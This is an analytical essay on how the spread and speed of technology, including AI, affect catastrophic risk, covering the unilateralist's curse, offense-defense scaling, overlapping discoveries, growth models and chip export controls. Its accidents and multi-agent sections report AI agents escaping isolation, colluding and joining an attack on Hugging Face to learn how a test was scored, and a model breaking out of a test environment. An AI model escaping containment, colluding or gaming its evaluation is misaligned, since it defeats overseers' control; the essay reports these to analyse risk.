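In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that the urn metaphor makes invention look random. He compares it to how a driver sees a broken-down car, as thousands of mysterious parts, when a good mechanic knows what each group of parts does and which ones tend to fail. Technologies are also connected, since new ones develop step by step from older ones. Ćirković wants researchers to map these connections so that people can identify the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn.

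Bostrom partly anticipates this. He suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colours, and he recommends slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. The disagreement is about how much anyone can foresee, but foresight prevents a dangerous discovery only if everyone capable of making it holds back. Szilard foresaw the atomic bomb years before anybody could build one, and two rival powers still had it by 1949. Detailed predictions of which technologies would be dangerous would also help people who want to develop them.

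*Drawing blanks and winning* (Engler and Fischer, 2024) tries to quantify the global catastrophic risk that comes with human ingenuity. This is difficult because no invention has destroyed civilisation yet. Suppose people have made 1,000 major inventions and survived them all. If each had a 0.3% chance of destroying civilisation, the chance of surviving all 1,000 would have been about 5%, and the next 1,000 would carry a 95% chance of disaster. If the true chance is one in a million per invention, the next 1,000 carry a risk of only 0.1%. Our survival so far fits the lower figure better, but it can't firmly exclude the higher one, and it is a poor guide if AI leads to new kinds of invention.

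*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* calls such estimates speculative for a similar reason. Human extinction would be unprecedented, and the risk tends to come from interactions between systems that are hard to model. The urn is therefore useful for sorting dangers into types, but not for estimating how likely they are.

### One malicious actor among many

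Suppose N actors can each cause a catastrophe, and each has the same small chance p of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that a particular actor doesn't is 1 − p, so the chance that none does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The yearly risk of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million, the risk grows with the number of actors as follows:

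| Capable actors | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0005% | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

These figures depend heavily on p. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, and notes that the terrorist groups Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. But many people who want to cause a catastrophe may fail. If one person in a million wants to and only 1% of those people succeed in a given year, p is one in a hundred million. With a million capable actors, the yearly risk is then 1%, which is still alarming but much lower than 63%.

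The assumption that actors are independent matters just as much. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that a certain kind of weapon works at all. If it works, each of a million actors has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with it that year; otherwise, none of them can. The average chance per actor is still one in a million, but the total risk is about 1%, because 99 times out of 100 everybody fails for the same reason. For a given average p, shared uncertainty of this kind always makes the total lower than the formula gives. Imitation can raise the total, because once somebody has destroyed a city, more people will think of doing the same.

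The value of p is also unlikely to stay constant as a technology spreads. The first people to have it may be specialists in a few laboratories, whose employers can check their backgrounds. Once anyone can download it, new users go through no such check, so the average p may rise. The average may instead fall if the people most determined to do harm get the technology early and most later users want it for harmless tasks such as homework.

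Ćirković adds that the size of the apocalyptic residual can change. He proposes that totalitarian rule radicalises many of the people who live under it, and calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humankind and invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence about real terrorists, but the idea raises a problem for Bostrom's remedies, which are near-total surveillance and effective world government. If they made ten times as many people want to destroy civilisation, they would have to stop nine out of ten attempts to keep the risk where it was. Bostrom admits that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government would be a single point of failure. He leaves open whether the remedies are worth it.

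He also estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would let one person kill a million people, a billion or everyone, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be one, thousands or anything in between. Halving the number of attackers prevents the disaster only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one, which is a narrow part of that range.

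The same reasoning applies to limits on access. Cutting the number of capable actors from a million to a thousand could greatly reduce the risk, but cutting it to half a million would make little difference. A policy that only slightly slows downloads would therefore probably do little to prevent malicious use.

### Well-meaning actors who disagree

Well-meaning actors can cause harm too. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider actors who all want what is best for everyone and can each take a step that affects them all. Each actor estimates the step's value and takes the step if the estimate is positive. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. Since one actor is enough, the most optimistic estimate determines what happens, so someone is too likely to take a harmful step. This problem, the unilateralist's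 curse, resembles an auction in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and pays too much.

In their model, the step has a true value V, and each actor's estimate is V plus a random error. F(x) is the probability that the error is below x. If V is negative, an actor correctly decides against the step with probability F(−V). The chance that at least one of N actors takes it anyway is

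1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has an 84% chance of correctly judging the step to be harmful. The harmful step happens 16% of the time with one actor, 58% with five and 82% with ten.

Any one actor is less likely to take a more harmful step, but with enough actors it can still be likely that someone will. If the true value is −3, a single actor goes ahead about once in 740 cases. With ten actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1.3%, and with a thousand it is 74%. So a plainly bad idea that a few laboratories might all reject may still be carried out when thousands of groups can act on it, even if they have the same judgement and the same good intentions.

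In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting. Many other people could have done so and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which perhaps only four governments knew. They published it because they thought secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether publishing it was a mistake.

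The percentages assume that nobody allows for the curse. A sensible actor would realise that their estimate only matters if everyone else has decided against the step, which is a reason to think the estimate is too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if good and bad steps are equally common and errors are typically as large as the values themselves, each of four actors should go ahead only if their estimate is above 1. This higher threshold cuts the chance that somebody takes a step whose true value is −1 from 50% to about 9%. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, therefore argues that people are wrong to think the curse inherently affects all actors.

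To correct for the curse, though, people have to know they are in this situation, and usually need a rough idea of how many others are too. The head of a large AI company can probably name the other companies that could build a certain model, but someone running a downloaded model at home has no idea how many other people have asked it about the same experiment and decided against it.

Actors who share their evidence, or consult the same AI model, will make similar errors. If their errors were identical, ten actors would take the harmful step no more often than a single actor, who takes it 16% of the time in the first example. But sharing evidence can be dangerous when the harmful step is publishing that information.

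*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that society needs people who act without everybody's consent. It notes that, as Bostrom and colleagues concede, history doesn't clearly support their proposed remedy of having actors hold back more when they could go ahead alone. This is a strong objection for ordinary inventions. The research institute that backed Carlson's photocopier also relied on its own judgement. But civilisation survived all these historical cases. Acting without everybody's consent can bring many useful inventions and still be a bad idea in a field where a single error could kill millions.

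### Accidents

The formula for malice also applies to accidents, with p as each actor's yearly chance of making a serious mistake. This p may be much larger than the one for malice, because everybody makes mistakes but very few people want to destroy civilisation. Suppose each operator of a powerful AI system has a 1% chance a year of losing control of it. With five operators, there is a 4.9% chance that at least one will lose control in a given year, and with a thousand, at least one is practically certain to.

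In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI only worked out a week later that its own agents had probably carried it out.

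Only one company was involved, and it was one of the richest and most experienced in the field. Wider access adds operators with less money for security and fewer people watching. Open-weight models also carry this risk. According to Ding and Anderson, Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of an environment where the AI Security Institute was testing it, although it didn't try to get into other companies' websites. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model has to contain it themselves.

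Still, the number of operators may be the wrong measure of risk, because the number of accidents depends on how much people use a system and how carefully they use it. If a thousand groups share the computing power one company used before, they don't necessarily have more accidents in total, and each accident is likely to involve fewer agents. People can also learn from small accidents. The danger is greater with technologies whose first accident could be a catastrophe, because the least careful operator matters most in those cases.

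### Whether defenders keep up

The calculations so far leave out defence. If defences improve as a capability spreads, each actor's chance of causing a catastrophe falls. Suppose the number of capable actors rises from a thousand to a million, and better defences cut that chance from one in a million per year to one in a billion. The yearly risk stays at 0.1%. The spread of AI therefore raises this risk only if defences improve too slowly to offset the extra actors.

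Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens as both sides put more resources into a conflict. Their model of hacking starts with a program that contains a fixed number of unknown flaws. The attacker and the defender search independently, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If there are ten flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, the attacker can use on average

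A × (10 − D) / 10

If both sides find the same number, better searching first helps the attacker and then the defender:

| Flaws found by each side | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where small armies leave gaps in the front line and larger ones can cover all of it. Defence wins in the end if the defender can cover every point of attack and hold any point it fully covers. It is doubtful that a warship under missile attack can do this, because some of its interceptors will always miss, and if it fires too many they get in each other's way. If it can't, more missiles on both sides would keep helping the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to later work.

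After the first few attackers, the number of usable flaws in the model depends almost entirely on how many the defender has left open. If the defender has found five of the ten flaws, an attacker who also finds five can use, on average, the 2.5 that the defender missed. Ten such attackers can together use almost all of the five that remain. Another thousand would find almost nothing new, although they may hit more victims.

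However, the model assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. By November 2026, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. If both sides found all ten flaws but the defender fixed only 12% of them, the attacker could use nearly nine, far more than in any case in the table. Maintainers may fix more in time, but until they do, AI that helps both sides find flaws leaves open-source software worse off.

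Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, is less worried about new technology. The main evidence in the debate over his essay is a graph of deaths in conflict, which shows no apparent long-run trend even though weapons have improved enormously. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance between offense and defense. For example, deaths may stay low even though attack has become easier, because two states that could easily destroy each other are too afraid to fight. The lack of a trend is mildly reassuring about wars between states, which fear retaliation, but much less so about attacks by people who don't mind dying.

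### What AI has added to the danger so far

The marginal risk of a new model is the risk it adds to that already posed by search engines, textbooks and older AI models. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese authors, Qi Haotian similarly says the danger depends partly on how much AI adds to an actor's existing skills. Qi's other factors include how fast the harm can spread and how weak the regulation is. A model that explains basic chemistry adds nothing for a chemist but may add a lot for a beginner, who may still fail at the practical work.

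Marginal risk is a fair standard for judging a single model, but it can mislead when people apply it to one release after another. Suppose each new open-weight model makes a certain attack 10% more likely to succeed than the last one did. Every release looks harmless compared with what was already available, yet after five releases the success rate is 61% higher. To know the effect of open-weight models as a whole, a developer has to compare the newest one with a world that has none.

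The best evidence on biology is a randomised laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks and compared those who could use AI models from mid-2025 with those who had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. For models of that generation, the trial does not support Kyle Chan's claim in the Brookings collection that AI tools can help unsophisticated groups develop biological weapons at an expert level.

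But if the two groups were about equally large, the percentages correspond to four people succeeding in one and five in the other. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI making no difference, lowering the success rate, or more than doubling it. The trial also tested beginners, so it doesn't measure how much AI helps trained biologists, who already have practical skills that beginners lack. AI models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published.

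Hackers are already misusing open-weight models. The clearest example is the use of DeepSeek's model in the attacks CrowdStrike reported in October 2026. Ding and Anderson explain that hackers are attracted to such models because they can run and adjust them privately.

The CrowdStrike finding, at least as Ding and Anderson report it, doesn't establish the marginal risk. Some of these hackers would presumably have attacked the same organisations with other tools, and nobody has published a count of the attacks that would have failed without the model. The attacks also fell far short of what Bostrom calls devastation. But they show that people with bad intentions find and use open-weight models once the models are good enough to be worth the effort.

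Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, expects models to become good enough at hacking, and soon at biology, to do real harm. If he is right about biology, even a small increase in each person's chance of causing a catastrophe could matter. If an open-weight model raised each capable actor's yearly chance from one in a billion to one in ten million, the total yearly risk from a thousand such actors would rise from 0.0001% to 0.01%. With a million actors, it would rise from 0.1% to almost 10%.

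## What happens when many discoveries arrive at once

The risk calculations so far cover one dangerous capability at a time and vary the number of people who have it. Under the fourth premise, grave harm also becomes more likely when discoveries arrive close together. This isn't obvious, because if people will make the same discoveries anyway, a faster pace might only bring the same risks sooner.

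### When a faster pace leaves the total unchanged

Suppose the next century would bring 20 major discoveries, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If AI compresses the century into a decade, the yearly risk is about ten times as high but lasts a tenth as long, so the total is still 18%, though the people alive in that decade would face all of it.

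Slow responses alone don't change this result. Suppose each discovery is dangerous for three years, until somebody finishes a defence against it. Twenty discoveries then add up to 60 years of exposure, whether they arrive quickly or slowly.

The total does rise if the danger keeps changing while people prepare for it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example of a delay that more thinking can't shorten. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because the law requires at least 15 days' public notice. If technology moved ten times as fast, it would advance as far in that month as it now does in ten months, so a defence against a new computer virus could be out of date before officials met to approve it.

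The total also rises if one discovery makes another more dangerous, or delays the response to it, while people are still unprepared for both.

### Counting the overlaps

Each of the 20 discoveries is "open" during the three years that society needs to respond to it. If the discoveries are spread over a century, an average of 0.6 are open at once (20 × 3 / 100), compared with 6 if they are spread over a decade. If discoveries arrive at random and an average of *m* are open, the average number of open pairs is *m*² / 2 and the average number of open trios is *m*³ / 6.

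| | 20 discoveries in a century | 20 discoveries in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Average number open | 0.6 | 6 |
| Average number of open pairs | 0.18 | 18 |
| Average number of open trios | 0.036 | 36 |
| Total years that pairs spend open together | 18 | 180 |

If discoveries arrive ten times as fast, a hundred times as many pairs overlap at any moment. But the fast period lasts only a tenth as long, so the total time pairs spend open grows tenfold. Suppose each year that a pair is open carries a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that neither discovery could cause alone. The total risk is then about 2% over the slow century and 16% over the fast decade.

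This illustration assumes that discoveries arrive independently, every response takes exactly three years, and every pair is equally dangerous. In reality most pairs won't interact, since a better battery, for example, has little to do with a new crop disease. If only one pair in 50 can interact, both totals shrink fiftyfold, but the ratio between them stays the same. The contrast would be sharper if discoveries arrived at regular intervals. With one every five years, the slow century would have no overlaps, because each response would end two years before the next discovery.

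The three-year response time matters most. If AI helped people respond about three times as fast, in a little under one year, the fast decade would have no more total overlap than the slow century, even with discoveries arriving ten times as fast. But if the same few people handle every response, each response takes longer as more discoveries are open, and the overlap grows faster than the table shows.

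### How one invention can make another more dangerous

A second-order effect comes from how people or other technologies respond to an invention, not from its direct use. Some of these effects arise because two technologies do something together that neither does alone. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press give a military example in their 2017 article *The New Era of Counterforce*. The certainty of retaliation deters a nuclear first strike, so states protect some of their weapons in hardened silos and hide others on trucks or in submarines. More accurate missiles threaten the silos, and better sensors threaten the hidden weapons. A state that faced only one of these threats could rely on the other kind of protection, but a state that faces both may doubt that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate.

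Missiles and sensors improved over decades, so states had time to respond with mobile launchers, decoys and quieter submarines. If missiles and sensors had improved as much within three years, a state's weapons might have become vulnerable before it could build any of these defenses.

An invention can also remove something that an older safeguard relied on. After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, governments confined the known samples of the virus to two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. This safeguard relied on nobody being able to make the virus without a sample. Then companies learned to make long stretches of DNA to order, mostly for ordinary research. In 2017 a Canadian team reported that it had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from DNA it had bought. DNA synthesis had unintentionally weakened the smallpox safeguard, and the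 people guarding the two laboratories could do nothing about it.

Some inventions do damage by making people hurry. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, months before the Second World War. Fear of a German bomb helped push the United States into a crash programme to build its own, although Germany never came close to having one. Later, missiles cut the warning of a nuclear attack to half an hour or less, so both superpowers prepared to launch their own missiles before the enemy's could land. In September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide whether to believe it, and correctly judged it a false alarm.

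Races between companies work in a similar way. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) concludes that the danger from such a race depends partly on market structure and institutions, which shape how competitors divide their resources between speed and safety. Several new technologies arriving at once could start several races, and a government that is losing one may take more risks in the others.

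Finally, unrelated technologies can interact because they need the same experts and officials. For example, in 2020 hospitals and laboratories moved staff and testing machines to COVID-19, and many patients stayed at home. The World Health Organization reported that new tuberculosis diagnoses fell by 18% that year, even though tuberculosis had not become rarer, and deaths from it rose. Similarly, a country with 40 people who understand both virology and security could struggle if an alarming new biological tool and a new way to attack hospital computers appeared in the same month.

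### Tightly coupled systems

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow studied how small failures combine. His main example is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where each failure was manageable alone. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and a relief valve opened to release pressure but failed to close. A light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

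Perrow argues that accidents like this are bound to happen in systems that have both interactive complexity, meaning that the parts interact in ways nobody fully foresees, and tight coupling, meaning that a failure in one part quickly affects the next. A reactor has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a cancelled lecture in one department doesn't stop the laboratory next door.

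A faster pace of invention could make society more like the reactor. A larger number of unsettled technologies can interact in more ways, and less time passes between a failure and its consequences. Slack can help even when nobody understands what caused the failure. On 6 May 2010, trading programs reacted to each other's sales and drove the American stock market down sharply within minutes. An automatic rule then stopped trading in one important futures market for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices soon recovered. But Perrow was writing about plants and vehicles, and society as a whole is much more loosely coupled. If one country adopts a harmful technology, others can see the damage and decide not to adopt it.

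AI systems that act on each other's outputs may tighten the coupling. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. Agents that share a goal may not coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete may collude. An error that would be acceptable in one agent can compound as others act on it, and agents that are too similar can fail at the same time. Suppose three power companies each use an AI system with a 1% chance of misjudging a certain kind of storm. All three would misjudge it one time in a million if the systems are independent, but perhaps one time in a hundred if they are copies of one model. The paper notes that developers nevertheless test AI systems in isolation. The attack on Hugging Face shows that such testing can miss what agents do together.

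Newer work on such cascades is mostly conceptual. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists ways groups of AI systems go wrong, such as echo chambers and misuse of shared resources, and notes that several of these can combine into a risk greater than the separate risks added together. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how failures spread within teams of people and AI systems, and argues that a technical fix to one part often misses the underlying cause. These papers are useful for deciding what to test, but they don't show how often failures spread.

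Interactions can also limit damage. A cyberattack that grounds all flights would slow an epidemic. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill everyone, because people live far apart and in different circumstances. They also warn against treating evidence for one step of a disaster as evidence for all of them. Anyone who predicts human extinction from a cascade has to explain why people would fail to interrupt it, why those in remote places would not survive, and why any survivors would never recover. The historical cases above support Bales's much weaker claim that a catastrophe from combined harms is plausible enough to study.

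### The argument that speed makes us safer

Some economists think faster progress is safer. If existing technology is already dangerous, slow progress leaves people exposed to it for longer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) develops this into the most detailed argument for faster progress. It considers existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

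Their basic model assumes that the yearly risk depends only on the current level of technology, *A*. They call this state risk. A world with nuclear weapons and no reliable way to prevent war has some risk every year, even if nobody invents anything. The total risk *X* comes from adding up, over all levels of technology,

(yearly risk at that level) × (years spent at that level)

and the probability of survival is e^(−*X*). Faster progress shortens the time at each level, so *X* falls. For example, suppose humanity has to pass through a stretch of technology with a yearly risk of 0.1%. If this takes 100 years, the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%. If it takes 50 years, the chance is about 4.9%.

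This holds even if the yearly risk goes up at first. Progress that brings forward a more dangerous level of technology also brings forward the level after it. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is eventually certain at any pace, so acceleration can't make survival less likely. Stopping permanently at today's level would also end in catastrophe, because even a small yearly risk eventually destroys civilisation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might then be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

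The basic model gives no reason to expect a safe future, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government that can give up consumption to reduce risk. The share of possible output that people still consume is *x*, and the yearly risk is

*k* × *A*^α × *x*^β

where *k* is a constant, α measures how much better technology adds to the danger, and β measures how much giving up consumption reduces it. As people get richer, another dollar of consumption is worth less to them and survival is worth more. If the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough, the best policy is to accept rising risk while people are poor and then pay more and more to bring it down. The yearly risk first goes up and then goes down, which economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth makes people rich enough to pay for safety sooner, and the prospect of a richer future gives them more reason to protect it now.

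In one example, today's yearly risk is 0.1% and starts to fall about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden leap of ten years of progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The increase is small, but people who worry about speed would expect a decrease.

Some evidence suggests that rich societies buy more safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that health has taken up a growing share of spending and that research on alternative energy has grown sharply. But health spending mostly protects the people who pay for it, whereas preventing a global catastrophe also protects countries that paid nothing, so each country has a reason to leave the expense to others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent only about $100 million specifically on reducing existential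 risk in 2020, though they think this greatly understates the relevant effort.

### When danger depends on the pace itself

The argument so far assumes that risk comes from having a technology. It may instead come from introducing new ones, as in Bostrom's urn. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, and they model it by multiplying the yearly risk by the pace of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). If policy stays fixed, the total then depends on the pace raised to the power ζ − 1, because a faster pace also shortens the exposure. For a tenfold increase in pace, this gives:

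| ζ | Yearly risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 0.1 times as high |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as high | 0.32 times as high |
| 1 | 10 times as high | Unchanged |
| 2 | 100 times as high | 10 times as high |

A ζ of 0 is pure state risk, and a ζ of 1 is the case of the 20 independent discoveries. The overlapping pairs correspond to a ζ of 2, because their number grows with the square of the pace. So the dispute is largely about what share of the danger comes from each source. A faster pace helps if the main problem is old weapons, but makes things worse if it is new technologies that interact before anyone has prepared for them.

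Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster progress could raise or lower transition risk, but show that good policy can change which of these happens. Once a society is giving up consumption for safety, faster progress lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β / (γ − 1), where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. In their example, β is 2 and γ is 1.5, so the limit is 5. Even overlapping pairs, with a ζ of 2, are below that limit and would not make faster progress more dangerous.

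The reason is that the government in the model reacts very strongly. With these values, a brief tenfold acceleration makes it cut consumption by about 84% while the acceleration lasts. The yearly risk then rises to about 2.5 times its old level instead of 100 times, and stays there for a tenth as long. No real government would do anything close to this, especially for a danger it had only just noticed. In the example, society doesn't begin to make such sacrifices for another 25 years. Until then the limit is 1, so a ζ of 2 makes faster progress more dangerous.

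In the model, safety also requires less sacrifice when discoveries come together. If two risky experiments take place at the same time, one year of sacrifice covers both, but if they take place in successive years, people have to make the sacrifice twice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say this assumption is reasonable for monitoring sewage for new viruses, which works equally well however many laboratories are active. It isn't reasonable for safety equipment that every laboratory needs. The opposite happened in 2020, when tuberculosis and COVID-19 competed for the same staff.

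The result also changes if protection improves at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the yearly risk is the level of technology divided by the square of the time that has passed. Humanity then has a chance of surviving forever if technology advances slowly enough, but catastrophe is certain if it advances too fast for protection to reduce the risk quickly enough. People who think laws and habits can't speed up with technology are in effect assuming that the world is like this example.

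The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) finds that the safest rate of progress is typically above zero and may easily be high. *Strategy* (2PM, 2026), a business blog post, quotes a passage about the case where danger grows more than in proportion to the pace of experiments. In that case, faster growth increases transition risk and the safest pace may be finite, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. This means permanent stagnation is not the safest choice, but a century of progress in a decade could still be far above the safest pace. 2PM therefore goes too far in concluding that people have to outrun risk because waiting can't remove it.

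### Who pays for safety, and when

Much of the criticism concerns the government in the model. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early version, participants objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that getting rich doesn't remove this fear. The United States and the Soviet Union became much richer during the Cold War and still built tens of thousands of warheads. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly says that lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. It adds that people may never take the necessary measures if they settle the values of very powerful AI systems before recognising the danger.

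The philosopher David Thorstad objected that the early version of the model tied risk to consumption, although the worst risks plausibly come from new technology, according to a *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*. Trammell and Aschenbrenner changed the model to make risk depend directly on the level of technology, and believe that it now withstands his criticism. Aschenbrenner had warned in his original draft that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and research yields less and less.

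These objections weaken the claim that growth leads to safety, but they don't show that slowing down would help. If governments won't pay for protection, a slower pace may just mean more years of danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) analyses this for one risk, the permanent loss of human control over AI. His scenario uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, a leading company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

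Gan then considers a rule that reserves most of the company's compute for customers and safety research, which stretches the 18 months to 30. If the safety research produces nothing useful, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because each dangerous AI model is in use for longer. But across ten versions of the model in which safety research works, similar rules lower the chance by 15 to 71 points. These figures are judgements, not measurements, but they show that the effect of such a rule depends heavily on whether people use the extra time to improve protection.

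A faster pace adds risk when discoveries interact and people need a fixed amount of time to respond, and both conditions have held in real cases. It also reduces the risk from existing dangers. Nobody has measured how large these effects are, so the claim that faster progress is more dangerous in general is unsupported. A tenfold acceleration is harder to defend than a modest one, because the number of overlaps grows with the square of the pace and no government could adjust its safety spending as the optimistic model requires.

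### Bringing protective inventions forward

Discoveries can also combine for defence. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Because other researchers had already worked out how to make synthetic messenger RNA and wrap it in tiny droplets of fat, Moderna could design a vaccine within days. The first volunteer received it in March. If the virus had appeared 20 years earlier, the same sequence would have been much less useful. Some of the 190 possible pairs among 20 discoveries will help defence in this way, but the earlier count of overlaps included every pair as a danger.

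Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in days, but testing and approval took most of a year. People could have done more of this work in advance, for instance by testing vaccines against related viruses.

Differential technological development is Bostrom's proposal to speed up protective inventions relative to dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also accept this idea, although their main argument is about speeding up everything equally. They say supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

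Having defences ready early greatly reduces overlaps. Suppose ten of the 20 discoveries in the fast decade arrive with a defence already in place. The average number open falls from 6 to 3, and the average number of open pairs falls from 18 to 4.5. Preparing for half of the discoveries therefore removes three-quarters of the overlaps. People don't need to know which pairs would have been dangerous, as long as they know which single discoveries to prepare for.

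One actor can also often provide protective technology alone, whereas holding back a dangerous tool usually requires others to cooperate. A single company or foundation can pay for a vaccine, a virus detector or repairs to widely used software, and everybody benefits even if no one else helps.

Protective inventions can be hard to tell from dangerous ones. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders only if somebody fixes the flaws, and research on how a virus might change helps both vaccine designers and people who want to make the virus more dangerous. Even a purely defensive invention can provoke a dangerous response. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because a country that could block a counterattack might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. Sewage monitoring, better ventilation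 and faster software repair are safer because they are of little use to an attacker and give rivals no reason to fear a first strike.

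## Ways of limiting access, and what each can hold back

Keeping dangerous capabilities from most people for a while is one way to gain time to build protective inventions. Governments and companies can do this at several points, from the sale of chips to the sale of synthetic DNA. Each measure blocks some of the routes by which capabilities spread, so its value depends on which routes stay open.

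### Chips and rented computing power

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can design or make them. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022. A year later, it changed the technical limits and added measures against evasion (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

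Renting AI chips is harder to control than buying them. A Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre imports nothing, so a rule about shipping goods to China doesn't apply. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using AI chips remotely, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The rule is too recent to show how well it works.

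Chip controls mainly limit the training of new models. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) cites estimates by Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10^25 operations, and that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 by 20 October. Yet the best Chinese models trail the frontier by only a few months, so distillation and better methods have presumably made up for much of the chip shortage. Nobody can observe how close these developers would be if they could buy all the chips they wanted.

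The controls do much less to stop people from running a model that already exists. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro fits in the memory of 24 Nvidia H200 chips, or three ordinary AI servers. A government can hardly stop every small group from renting that many chips, even though it may be able to stop a rival country from assembling 100,000 advanced ones.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports chip controls mainly because he fears that an authoritarian government could build stronger models than the United States and gain lasting military superiority. In a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, he argues that China can't make enough chips of its own to overtake the most advanced American models. He adds that the controls indirectly reduce misuse by others, because they make it harder to train models outside American jurisdiction.

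US export controls on AI chips reduce American chipmakers' sales and give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. They will matter less once that industry catches up, and the US government can relax them before then. In December 2025, for example, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

### Guarding unreleased weights

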